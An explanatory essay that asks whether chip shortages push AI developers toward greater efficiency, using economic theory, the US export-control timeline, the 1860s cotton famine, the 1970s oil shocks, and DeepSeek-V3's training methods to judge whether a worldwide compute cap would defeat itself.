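# Does a shortage of AI chips make AI more efficient, and would that defeat a cap on chips?

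## The claim that scarce chips make AI developers more efficient

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, many of which come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. Chinese companies have still released capable models, and some, most famously DeepSeek, have published methods for getting more work out of each chip. Many commentators have concluded that, in general, developers who cannot get enough chips will find ways to need fewer.

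This matters beyond trade policy because some proposals for controlling advanced AI would have governments agree on a worldwide limit on chips, or on the computation used for any one model. If a shortage leads developers to find better methods, such a limit partly defeats itself. The limit would remain almost fully effective if those methods made up for a tenth of the missing computation, but would be pointless if they made up for all of it. Critics of caps expect a shortage to prompt large improvements, or expect improvements to accumulate over the years until a fixed limit means little. Defenders answer that a slower rise in capability is still worth having, and that finding better methods itself takes chips.

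### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A thousand chips that each run at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in $10^7$ seconds, a little under four months.

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, software uses a huge amount of text or other data to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Training a model takes a large amount of compute once, whereas inference takes little per answer but recurs with every question. The same chips can often do both, so using less compute for one frees chips for the other.

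Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Multiplying it by the compute that the chips actually perform gives effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Suppose that the thousand chips above train a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and researchers then find a method that reaches the same capability with half as much compute. If the old method's algorithmic efficiency is 1, the new method's is 2, and the same chips supply $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of effective compute in the same four months. A rule that took away 500 of the chips would bring effective compute back to $10^{25}$ FLOP, the amount before the discovery. The arithmetic is the same whatever led the researchers to the method.

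*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. That figure multiplies a 300,000-fold rise in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The 25-fold gain is uncertain because it may not represent AI as a whole, and the gain on new capabilities might have been 100-fold or more.

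Effective compute is a simplification, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, lists what it leaves out. An innovation may cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and ten for a very large one, so no single number describes its effect. Progress may also be faster at making existing capabilities cheaper than at reaching new ones, but effective compute treats both alike. Some training steps have to run one after another, so extra chips cannot speed them up. *GATE* still uses the concept as a useful abstraction, partly because major AI laboratories plan with it.

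For a cap, what probably matters most is that some efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains that held at any scale. Together these came to less than tenfold, roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Other innovations help only as compute grows, so a limit on physical compute would also slow some of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency can't be assumed to keep improving at its old pace under a cap.

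### Saving in training, saving in inference, and using chips more fully

Developers can reduce the compute needed for training by using better training data and better training procedures. They can also use a mixture of experts, a model design in which only a small part of the parameters is active for each token (a word or piece of a word). This lets a model have a great many parameters without calculating with all of them at every step.

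More efficient inference lowers the cost of each answer. The savings may come from fewer operations or from a smaller KV cache, the record of earlier text that a model keeps in fast memory while it writes. A long document fills that memory quickly, so a chip can run out of room for more users well before it reaches the limit of its computing speed.

A developer can also get more computation from its chips without changing the model. Chips run below their rated speed because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. If the thousand chips in the example were each rated at $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, they would be running at 50% of that speed. Better scheduling that raised this to 75% would yield $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the same four months. In the formula, this increases physical compute and leaves algorithmic efficiency unchanged.

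How much each of these savings weakens a cap depends on what the cap counts. A chip-output cap limits how many AI chips factories may make in a year. The world's stock of chips would keep growing under it until old chips were retired as fast as new ones arrived, and developers could divide that stock between training and inference as they liked. Every one of the savings would let them do more with it.

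A training cap limits the compute that may go into any one model. If the cap counts operations performed, using chips more fully lets a developer finish a run sooner but does not raise the limit. The cap does not cover inference, so developers who make inference more efficient are free to use more compute on each answer. Better training methods threaten the cap directly because they produce more capability from the permitted compute.

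Export controls restrict who may buy which chips, so developers in one country face a shortage while those elsewhere keep expanding. Chinese developers can read research that others did with plentiful chips, and much less of that research would exist under a worldwide cap. But a worldwide cap would set far more people to work on saving compute than export controls have. Evidence from China could therefore overstate or understate how much a worldwide cap would improve efficiency.

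### Hicks and the idea of induced invention

The claim has a much older form in economics. In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks called a change in the relative prices of factors (inputs to production, such as labour or capital) "a spur to invention". He expected the resulting inventions to be "directed to economising the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". He called such inventions "induced" and all others "autonomous".

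Hicks argued that so many inventions save labour because capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively more expensive and gave inventors a constant reason to economise on it. He considered two other explanations. Labour-saving machines cause more social friction than other inventions, so people notice them more, and the physics and mechanics of the age may have lent themselves to machinery. He judged neither sufficient, but he was arguing from plausibility and had no measurements of invention. Similar explanations could apply to AI. An efficient model from a company short of chips attracts more news coverage than the same efficiency gain inside a rich laboratory, and the field may have reached a stage at which large savings were available to anyone who looked for them.

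Hicks wrote about prices, but his logic also applies to export controls, which limit quantities. A developer that cannot buy more chips at the list price will value each chip it has at more than it paid, and will assign engineers to use its chips more efficiently. Whether invention favors the scarce input or the plentiful one depends on how easily one can replace the other, and later economists developed a fuller theory of this.

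Earlier or wider use of known methods can also look like induced invention to an outsider. Hicks observed that when an input becomes more expensive, producers may take up existing techniques that were not profitable before. A developer short of chips may do this with a design that someone else published years earlier. This does save chips, but the stock of unused techniques is finite. Hicks argued that in an economy without new invention, the better applications get used up and substitution becomes harder. Developers would reach this limit under a cap that lasted for years, though a burst of savings in the first year or two could hide it.

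Other efficiency gains would have come without a shortage. The 25-fold gain from 2012 to 2018 predates the controls on AI chips, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. These gains would continue to some extent under a cap and make a fixed limit less effective over time. But a cap undermines itself only if it causes extra savings, and these gains give no reason to think it does.

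Hicks also divided induced inventions into two kinds. Some are profitable only at the new prices, and these reduce the effects of a shortage without overcoming it. Others would have been profitable even at the old prices, had anyone known of them. If a chip shortage produced methods of the second kind, developers with plenty of chips would adopt them too, and the shortage would have raised efficiency everywhere. Hicks thought such inventions "perhaps not very common" and most likely to matter where producers had long kept to conservative methods. That hardly describes AI, although laboratories with ample chips may still have neglected savings that didn't seem worth a month of an engineer's time.

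### The US export controls, October 2022 to early 2026

Most of the modern evidence comes from Chinese developers, so the dates of the US export controls matter. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives its own account of them, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the chips that Nvidia redesigned to stay within the rules. The table's entry for January 2026 comes from *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls.

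| Date | What the US government did | Effect on Nvidia chips for China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 (Nvidia dates the first announcement to August) | Began to require licences for advanced AI chips | A100 and H100 restricted; Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips | *2026 Annual Report*; Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Widened the rules to cover total processing performance and performance density | A800 and H800 restricted; Nvidia announces the H20 in November | Congressional Research Service |
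| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments | *2026 Annual Report* |
| August 2025 | Licensed some H20 sales | About $60 million in revenue follows | *2026 Annual Report* |
| January 2026 | Moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review | Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold to US customers | Bureau of Industry and Security |
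| February 2026 | Granted a first licence for small amounts of the H200 | No revenue yet | *2026 Annual Report* |

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported on 24 February that no sales had gone through and that Nvidia did not yet know whether China would let any of the chips in. A further rule, in force from 19 November 2026, extended US export controls on chips to remote access through data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

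The shortage did not exactly follow the dates of these rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that advance signs of new controls may have let Chinese firms stockpile chips. Smuggling has been common enough that US officials have promised to step up enforcement. Legal sales were also large at times. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, made before the licence requirement stopped them. Chinese developers have had fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals, but for most of the period they were not cut off.

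### Three tests for a claimed case

An efficient model from a developer short of chips does not by itself show that the shortage made it efficient, because other causes can produce the same result. Three questions help to settle whether the shortage was the cause in a particular case.

One test of the claim is whether the method came after the shortage. If researchers had published it before chips ran short, the developer adopted a known method, though perhaps sooner than it would have otherwise. Dates can mislead, because a company that expects a restriction may start work before it arrives, and a company with a large stock of chips may not be affected for a year. A method's appearance after the shortage is only weak evidence that the shortage led to it, since a great deal of AI research of every kind has appeared since October 2022.

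One test of whether scarcity led to an efficiency gain is whether the method saves the input that was short. That input depends on the chip. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the links over which chips exchange data, so a developer responding to that limit would reduce traffic between chips. The H20 has fewer processing cores but memory well suited to inference, so its users have more reason to reduce arithmetic. A method that saves something the developer had plenty of needs another explanation. The test is less useful when a developer simply has too few chips, because then nearly any saving helps.

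If an American laboratory with many more chips independently developed the same method as a Chinese laboratory at about the same time, the method would probably have come without the shortage. Copying has to be ruled out first, because a laboratory that adopts a published Chinese technique shows that the technique is good, not whether the shortage led to it. The comparison is between a severe shortage and a milder one, since American companies also pay heavily for chips and want more of them. An American precedent is good evidence that the shortage didn't cause the invention, but the lack of a published one is only weak evidence that it did, because American companies keep many of their methods secret.

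## The British cotton shortage of the 1860s and what it did to invention

The British cotton shortage during the American Civil War is an unusually clean case for economists studying sudden shortages. Britain's cotton mills imported all their raw cotton. In 1860, 77% of it came from the United States, almost all from southern ports that the Union Navy blockaded from April 1861. The mills' output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut. The mills turned mainly to India, whose share of their imports rose from 17% in 1860 to 74% in 1862.

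Indian cotton was a poor replacement. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gin, the American machine for pulling out seeds, cut the already short fibres to pieces. Middlemen on the way to port added dirt and salt water to increase the weight, and exporters pressed the bales so tightly that the fibres were hard to separate. Most of the trouble therefore came before spinning, in the gins, the machines that loosened and beat the fibre (openers and scutchers), and the carding machines that combed out dirt.

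### Patents for machines that handled Indian cotton

*Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) uses the American Civil War to test whether a shortage changes what inventors work on. The data, described in a 2014 manuscript of the paper, come from about 1,500 pages of British patent records for 1855 to 1876. Hanlon compared patents for the three kinds of machinery that mattered most for Indian cotton with patents in the 19 other large groups of preparation and spinning technology. Before the war, patents in the three groups equalled about 4 to 6% of those in the others. The ratio rose above 15% at its peak in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867.

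Hanlon's main estimate is that the logarithm of patents in the three groups rose by 1.127 more than in the others during the war, which means roughly three times as many patents as expected from the comparison groups. Because three groups is a small number for a statistical test, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible choices of three groups out of the 22. Practically none gave an effect as large as the real one. A much more conservative test still put the probability of so large an effect arising by chance at 4.4%. When he counted only patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years, a sign that the invention had some value, the estimate was larger but was not statistically significant in the conservative test.

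The new machines also reached the mills. The surviving order books of Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, show no gin sales before the war. The company then went through four gin designs in four years. Its customers placed 53 orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines they already owned. By Hanlon's rough calculation, the share of Indian cotton lost as waste fell from 22% in 1862 to between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866–1868.

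For other cotton, most of it American, waste stayed at about 10%. Inventors had improved the use of Indian cotton, which had become relatively plentiful, but there is little sign that they found ways to get more yarn from American cotton, which was scarce. Even with Indian cotton, a mill that cut its waste from 22% to 15.5% got only about 8% more yarn from each pound, while the industry had lost up to half its output. The machines may also have raised productivity in ways other than cutting waste, but the mills still ran far below their prewar rate during the war.

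Prices are a second measure of what the inventions were worth. The price of Indian cotton relative to American fell sharply at the start of the war, as expected when an input becomes relatively abundant. It rebounded from October 1862 and then stayed at or above its pre-war level until about 1874, although Indian cotton was still far more plentiful relative to American than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American, but their markets were too small to attract much invention of their own, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. A shift in demand towards cheap cloth can't easily explain the rebound, because Hanlon compared Indian cotton with low-grade American cotton, and such a shift should have raised both prices.

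Hanlon concedes that learning by doing could produce much the same pattern. Engineers who had to build machines for Indian cotton may have become better at it through practice, without considering which invention would be most profitable. Expectations about future supply probably mattered too. By August 1862 *The Economist* was warning that American cotton might stay scarce and expensive long after the war, perhaps for ever. A machine maker who believed that had more reason to pay for a new design than one who expected the old supply to return within a year.

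### When inventors improve the plentiful input

Hanlon took his predictions from the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, which builds on Hicks's idea by comparing what inventors can earn from improving each input. A shortage has two opposing effects on those earnings. Goods made with the scarce input become more expensive, which raises the value of machines that help make them. But machines built for the plentiful input can be sold to more producers. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

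Suppose that producers combine a scarce input $S$ and a plentiful input $P$, and that $A_S$ and $A_P$ stand for how efficiently they use each. With $\sigma$ as the elasticity of substitution, a standard formula for output is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(A_S S)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(A_P P)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If producers pay for each input according to what it adds to output, their spending divides as follows:

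$$\frac{\text{spending on } S}{\text{spending on } P} = \left(\frac{A_S S}{A_P P}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Making an input 1% more efficient is worth as much as having 1% more of it, so inventors gain most by improving the input that takes the larger share of spending. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Producers switch away from the scarce input, its share of spending falls, and inventors gain more by improving the plentiful one. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Producers cannot do without the scarce input, so its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls. Its share of spending therefore rises, and inventors gain more by improving it.

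A hypothetical industry starts with 100 units of each of two inputs, both with an efficiency of 1, and an output of 100. A shortage then halves the supply of one input.

| Elasticity | Output after the shortage | Scarce input's share of spending | Output if the scarce input is then used 10% more efficiently | Output if the plentiful input is then used 10% more efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (substitutes) | 73.6 | 39% | 76.4 | 78.1 |
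| 0.5 (complements) | 66.7 | 67% | 71.0 | 68.8 |

The same 10% improvement raises output more when applied to the plentiful input in the upper row, and to the scarce input in the lower row. It does not come close to restoring output to 100 in either row.

The theory also accounts for the price rebound. In Acemoglu's model, the ratio of the two inputs' efficiencies eventually becomes proportional to $(S/P)^{\sigma-1}$, so the ratio of their prices becomes proportional to $(S/P)^{\sigma-2}$. If the elasticity $\sigma$ is 2, invention exactly offsets the change in supply and the old relative price returns. If it is above 2, the plentiful input ends up relatively more expensive than before the shortage. Hanlon cites the economist Douglas Irwin's estimate of 1.96 for American and Indian cotton, which fits the rebound well. Hanlon's own estimate was above 5.5, but he had too few years of data for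 a precise figure, so he doesn't claim to have tested the formula.

### The oil shocks of the 1970s

In the 1970s, disruptions to Middle Eastern supply pushed up the price of oil, and the American economy had no close substitute for fossil fuel. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) estimates that energy and the other inputs, capital and labour, can hardly replace each other in the short run. According to the theory, inventors should then have worked on ways to save energy.

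They infer energy efficiency from a formula like the one above, using US data on output, energy use and energy's share of costs. In their 2019 working version, with an elasticity of 0.02, energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from then until 2009. The growth of services, which may need less energy than manufacturing, could account for some of the change, but they find a similar though weaker change within manufacturing alone.

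Energy saving eased the shortage over decades. American fossil fuel use kept growing after 1973, but more slowly. The 2019 version projects that energy's share of income would settle at around 7%, but would eventually approach 100% without further energy-saving invention. Efficiency growing at 2.54% a year takes about 28 years to double.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 for energy technologies such as solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat. He found that higher energy prices increased energy patents' share of all patents. In a 1998 draft, a 10% price rise was associated with an increase of about 6% in that share by the following year. The published elasticities differ, so this figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

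The response also faded while the shortage was still getting worse. Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of the fields had peaked in the late 1970s. Federal support was then at its highest, so a loss of public money does not explain the decline. Popp attributes it to inventors beginning to run out of promising ideas.

### The supply of ideas

That explanation points to the main weakness of the theory of induced innovation, which is that it deals mostly with what inventors want to find and very little with what they can find. Popp measured what they could find by counting how often later inventors cited each year's patents, adjusting for the patents' age and for changes in citing habits. In most energy fields, newer patents proved less useful to later inventors than older ones had been. In the 1998 draft, a typical year's change in this measure altered patenting by 6.8%, compared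 with about 3.4% for a typical year's change in energy prices.

In a 1999 draft, Popp shows that estimates also understate how much patents responded to prices if they leave out his measure of existing knowledge. A researcher who saw little invention during a shortage might wrongly conclude that inventors had ignored prices, when they had tried and found little.

Existing ideas can produce quick results in a shortage. Popp suggests that some of the first patents after the oil shock were for ideas that inventors took "off the shelf" once prices made them worth selling. Clancy, in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, finds the same pattern in other crises and concludes that "necessity and knowledge are the parents of invention". American aircraft makers in the Second World War, for example, greatly increased their output per worker and per machine, and the factories already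 closest to full capacity improved the most. But much of the gain came from production-line methods already proven in other industries. Hicks's point that the stock of unused techniques runs out applies here too, and a cap on compute could also limit the experiments that produce new ones.

The people who could do the work may also be scarce. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) finds that very few inventors patent in both clean and fossil-fuel electricity technology. It estimates that a rise in natural gas prices equal to the social cost of carbon, the damage done by its emissions, would increase clean patenting by about a third. AI researchers may move between problems more easily than turbine engineers, since much of their work is software, but these studies don't settle whether they do.

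Patents are an imperfect record of invention, because companies in some industries prefer secrecy and the tendency to patent varies over time. Popp adjusted for changes in overall patenting by using shares of all patents. AI laboratories are secretive, so a similar count for AI would probably miss much of what they invent.

### Whether saving energy slowed other progress

Research on saving a scarce input uses people and money that could have gone to something else. Economists call this crowding out. If it happened in AI, a chip shortage would raise efficiency partly at the expense of other advances, so the gain in efficiency would overstate the gain in capability.

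The US data give some support to the idea. As energy-saving technology sped up in the 1970s, the technology that makes capital and labour more productive slowed down. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, reported that the two tend to move in opposite directions over the medium run. But Clancy warns that the pattern rests on only three periods. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's model of the choice between the two kinds of research also assumes that the total amount of research is fixed, which makes some crowding out inevitable. A shortage could also bring in new researchers.

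The trade-off depends on the scarce input's share of total costs. In the model's long run, the rate at which an economy can trade one kind of progress for the other equals the ratio of the two cost shares. If energy takes 5% of costs, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in the efficiency of capital and labour adds 1.9 points to annual growth in energy efficiency. If the scarce input takes half of all costs, the trade is one for one. Chips are a much larger part of an AI laboratory's costs than fuel is of a national economy's, so if the model carries over, a laboratory would have to give up far more of its other progress for the same gain in compute efficiency.

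Patent counts don't show whether invention in other areas slowed. Popp found that energy's share of patents rose, which could mean more invention in total or the same amount with more of it directed at energy. Hanlon found no wartime increase in patents for weaving or in other industries, but he did not test for a decrease.

### What would take the place of Indian cotton when chips are short

The nearest equivalent is a supply of older or weaker chips. These are probably close substitutes for the best chips, because they perform the same operations but more slowly, with less memory or with slower links between them. Under the theory, a developer cut off from the best chips would work on software that makes many weaker ones act together. That software can keep a laboratory working under export controls, but it does not reduce the number of operations a model needs, so it would not help against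 a training cap that counts operations.

If a cap on chip output covered only chips above some level of performance, factories could make more of the chips just below it, much as India sent Britain more cotton during the shortage. Britain received 680,500 bales from India in 1857 and 1,866,610 in 1866. A cap on the total computing power of all new AI chips would prevent most of this substitution, but it would not cover chips already in use.

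Memory can also replace some calculation. A developer can store results that a model would otherwise recompute, or use a mixture of experts, which needs a lot of memory for the amount of calculation it does. But most fast memory is in the same package as the processor, so a limit on chips would limit that memory too. Ordinary computer memory, which is slower, would remain available.

Engineers' time can partly substitute for chips. Engineers can write code that uses more of a chip's speed, but they need chips to test new training methods. How far researchers can replace compute in that work is disputed. Better data can also reduce the compute needed for training, since a model may learn as much from a small, well-chosen collection as from a large, repetitive one. Choosing the data takes labour and some compute, and generating new data with another model can take a lot of compute.

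If a worldwide cap covered nearly all computing power, AI developers would be more like oil users in the 1970s than like the cotton mills. They could shift some work to memory, people and data, but an AI model cannot run without computation. Under the theory, research would then go into reducing the compute needed, as critics of caps expect. The 1970s figures are no guide to how fast this would happen in AI, where efficiency was already improving quickly without a cap.

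## DeepSeek-V3: a model trained on 2,048 export-limited Nvidia chips

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In his first public interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said he had set up DeepSeek as a separate company because large AI models had no direct connection with finance.

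DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, and reported that the final training run cost less than $6 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed the other open models and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's methods, and its engineers later explained which ones they had designed around the chip. V3 is therefore a better case than most for checking whether scarcity led to efficiency.

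### How a slower link holds up training

Nvidia built the H800 on the same architecture as the H100. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia made two cuts to comply with the US rules. It reduced the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training hardly uses. It also reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, the direct connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

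V3 has 671 billion parameters, far more than one chip can hold in memory, so DeepSeek had to spread the model over many chips. Each chip needs results from other chips and sits idle if those results arrive late. Suppose that in each training step an H100 calculates for 100 milliseconds and waits another 20 for data. An H800 calculates just as fast, but the same transfers take 2.25 times as long. The wait grows to 45 milliseconds, which lengthens the step from 120 milliseconds to 145, or by 21%. A developer can recover most of that loss by sending less data or by giving the chips something to calculate while the data travel.

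DeepSeek's cluster used NVLink to connect the eight chips within each server and a slower network, InfiniBand, to connect the servers to each other. InfiniBand carried 50 GB/s per chip. The H800's NVLink carries about 160 GB/s in each direction in practice, so it was roughly three times as fast as InfiniBand even after the cut. The H800's restrictions did not affect InfiniBand, so a cluster of H100s with the same network adapters would have had the same bottleneck between servers.

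DeepSeek also had few chips. Its network design could have connected up to 16,384, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They contrast this with the clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at Google, Meta and xAI, and at Alibaba and ByteDance, two Chinese companies subject to the same controls.

### Mixture of experts, which saves arithmetic and adds traffic

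In all but the first three of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of calculation with 257 small ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. For each token, the model also scores the other 256 and uses the eight with the highest scores. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For V3's 37 billion active parameters, that comes to 222 billion operations per token, or 222 GFLOP. DeepSeek's own figure is about 250 GFLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 GFLOP. Training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would therefore take about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for Llama, compared with about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ for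 V3.

The size of the saving depends on which model V3 is compared with. Alibaba's Qwen 72B, which also uses all its parameters for every token, needs 394 GFLOP, only 1.6 times as much as V3, though Alibaba's later 72-billion-parameter model did worse than V3 on DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek did not train a conventional model until it matched V3, which it would have had to do to isolate the saving from the mixture-of-experts design.

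Mixture of experts also makes the link problem worse. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts across 64 chips in eight servers, so in layer after layer, each token's data had to travel to the chips that held its eight experts, and the results had to return. DeepSeek estimated that the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating if they had done the two in turn.

DeepSeek reduced this traffic by changing the model. If a token's eight experts sat in eight different servers, its data would cross InfiniBand eight times. Instead, the model first picks the four servers whose experts score best for that token, then chooses the eight experts from those four. The data cross InfiniBand at most four times, once per server, and NVLink passes them on to the right chips inside each server. This halves the worst-case traffic on the slowest connection, but the model can't use the best eight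 experts when they are spread over more than four servers.

Experts also have to be about equally busy, or some chips sit idle while others work. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number, which is added to the expert's score only when selecting which experts to use. After every training step, the software lowers this number by a small fixed amount for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. V3 kept only a tiny penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single piece of text.

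### Doing without tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism, one of several ways to divide a model among chips, splits each large multiplication so that every chip calculates part of the answer. The chips then have to combine the parts in every layer, usually over NVLink, so the H800's reduced NVLink speed slows this method in particular. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided it in training for this reason.

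DeepSeek also had to save memory, because a chip that does not split its multiplications with other chips has to hold more of the model's data. DeepSeek's software discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. It also moved a running average of the parameters, which DeepSeek used to check progress, to the server's ordinary memory.

DeepSeek used a pipeline of 16 stages instead of tensor parallelism, with each stage holding a group of consecutive layers. Each batch of text passes through the stages in order, and the corrections then pass back in reverse. Later stages are idle until the first batch reaches them, and earlier stages are idle while they wait for the last corrections.

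DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for this pipeline, feeds in batches from both ends at once. In a 16-stage pipeline, this reduces idle time from 15 times the duration of one stage's work, under the standard one-ended schedule, to 7 times. However, the chips must store two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek drew on published schedules, including ZeroBubble (2023), from which it took the idea of splitting the backward pass in two.

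DualPipe also overlaps communication with calculation. Each chip handles two pieces of work at once, one going forward through the model and one coming back. While the chip calculates for one piece, the data for the other are in transit. If calculation and communication each take one second, doing them in turn takes two seconds and overlapping them takes one. A slower link therefore adds no time unless a transfer takes longer than the calculation it overlaps. In the example above, the H800's 45 milliseconds of transfers would fit within its 100 milliseconds of calculation.

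To manage the traffic for this overlap, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15%. Zhao and colleagues also measured 2.06 seconds of pipeline idle time in each 19.9-second training step. The chips performed about 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Some of the loss is unavoidable, but a developer under a cap could still have gotten more from the same chips.

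DeepSeek's engineers tried to send less data between chips by designing a number format that spaces its values logarithmically, which uses fewer bits with little loss of accuracy. It worked in tests on small models, but the overhead of converting the numbers on the chips could reach 50% to 100%, and DeepSeek did not use the format in V3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future chips include hardware for the conversion, which a developer short of chips cannot arrange for itself.

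### Training with 8-bit numbers

Chips store decimal numbers in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8 bits instead of its 16-bit baseline. This doubles the theoretical speed of the arithmetic and halves both the memory that many of the numbers need and the data that each token sends to its experts. The experts' results still came back in 16 bits, because that step needed the accuracy.

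An 8-bit format can represent only a narrow range of values, so software scales each group of numbers until the largest fits. A single unusually large number can then make the small ones in its group round to zero. DeepSeek reduced this error by using small groups, each with its own scale. A group was 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and a 128-by-128 block for the parameters.

The H800 itself caused a second problem. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and the chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. When DeepSeek tested random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial total to another part of the chip after every 128 products and added it up there in 32 bits. One group of threads could do this while another kept multiplying, so the chip lost little time.

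Before using the method on V3, DeepSeek tested it by training two smaller models for about one trillion tokens. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

The H100 has the same weakness in 8-bit addition as the H800, because the two chips share an architecture. Nvidia had supported 8-bit training for some time, and Zhao and colleagues write only that no open large model had used it before V3. Closed laboratories may have used it without saying so. DeepSeek seems to have done the hard engineering needed to make a known saving, available to everyone, work at scale.

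### Latent attention and multi-token prediction

A language model generates text using attention, which compares the current token with all previous ones. For each earlier token, the KV cache stores keys, which are used to calculate relevance, and values, which hold the content. During generation, a chip can spend more time fetching these from memory than calculating.

Standard attention runs many comparisons, or heads, side by side. With V3's 128 heads of 128 numbers each, it would store 16,384 numbers for the keys and as many again for the values, for every token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers and a separate 64-number key that carries the token's position. The model learns the compression during training and expands the summary when it needs it. For 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache per token is

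$$(512 + 64) \times 61 \times 2 = 70{,}272 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 70 KB. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB, although it already uses grouped-query attention, an earlier method in which several heads share keys and values. For a document of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 9 GB in V3 and 66 GB in Llama. Saving memory lets one chip serve more users at a time, but it does very little to reduce the operations needed for training.

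Latent attention came from DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024. The Chinese outlet Waves reported at the time that V2 cost users one yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the price of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of that of GPT-4 Turbo. In a July 2024 interview with Waves, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said the price left a small profit. That is his own account, and GPT-4 Turbo's price included whatever margin OpenAI chose to charge, so the 70-fold gap does not measure a difference in compute.

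Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the next token and the one after it. The model can then learn more from each passage of training text, which may reduce the data it needs. DeepSeek adapted the idea from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. When V3 answers questions, the component that predicts the second token guesses it in advance, and the full model checks the guess, which is right 80% to 90% of the time. Text appears 1.8 times as fast, but the total amount of text the chips can produce for all users falls slightly, so the technique doesn't save any chips.

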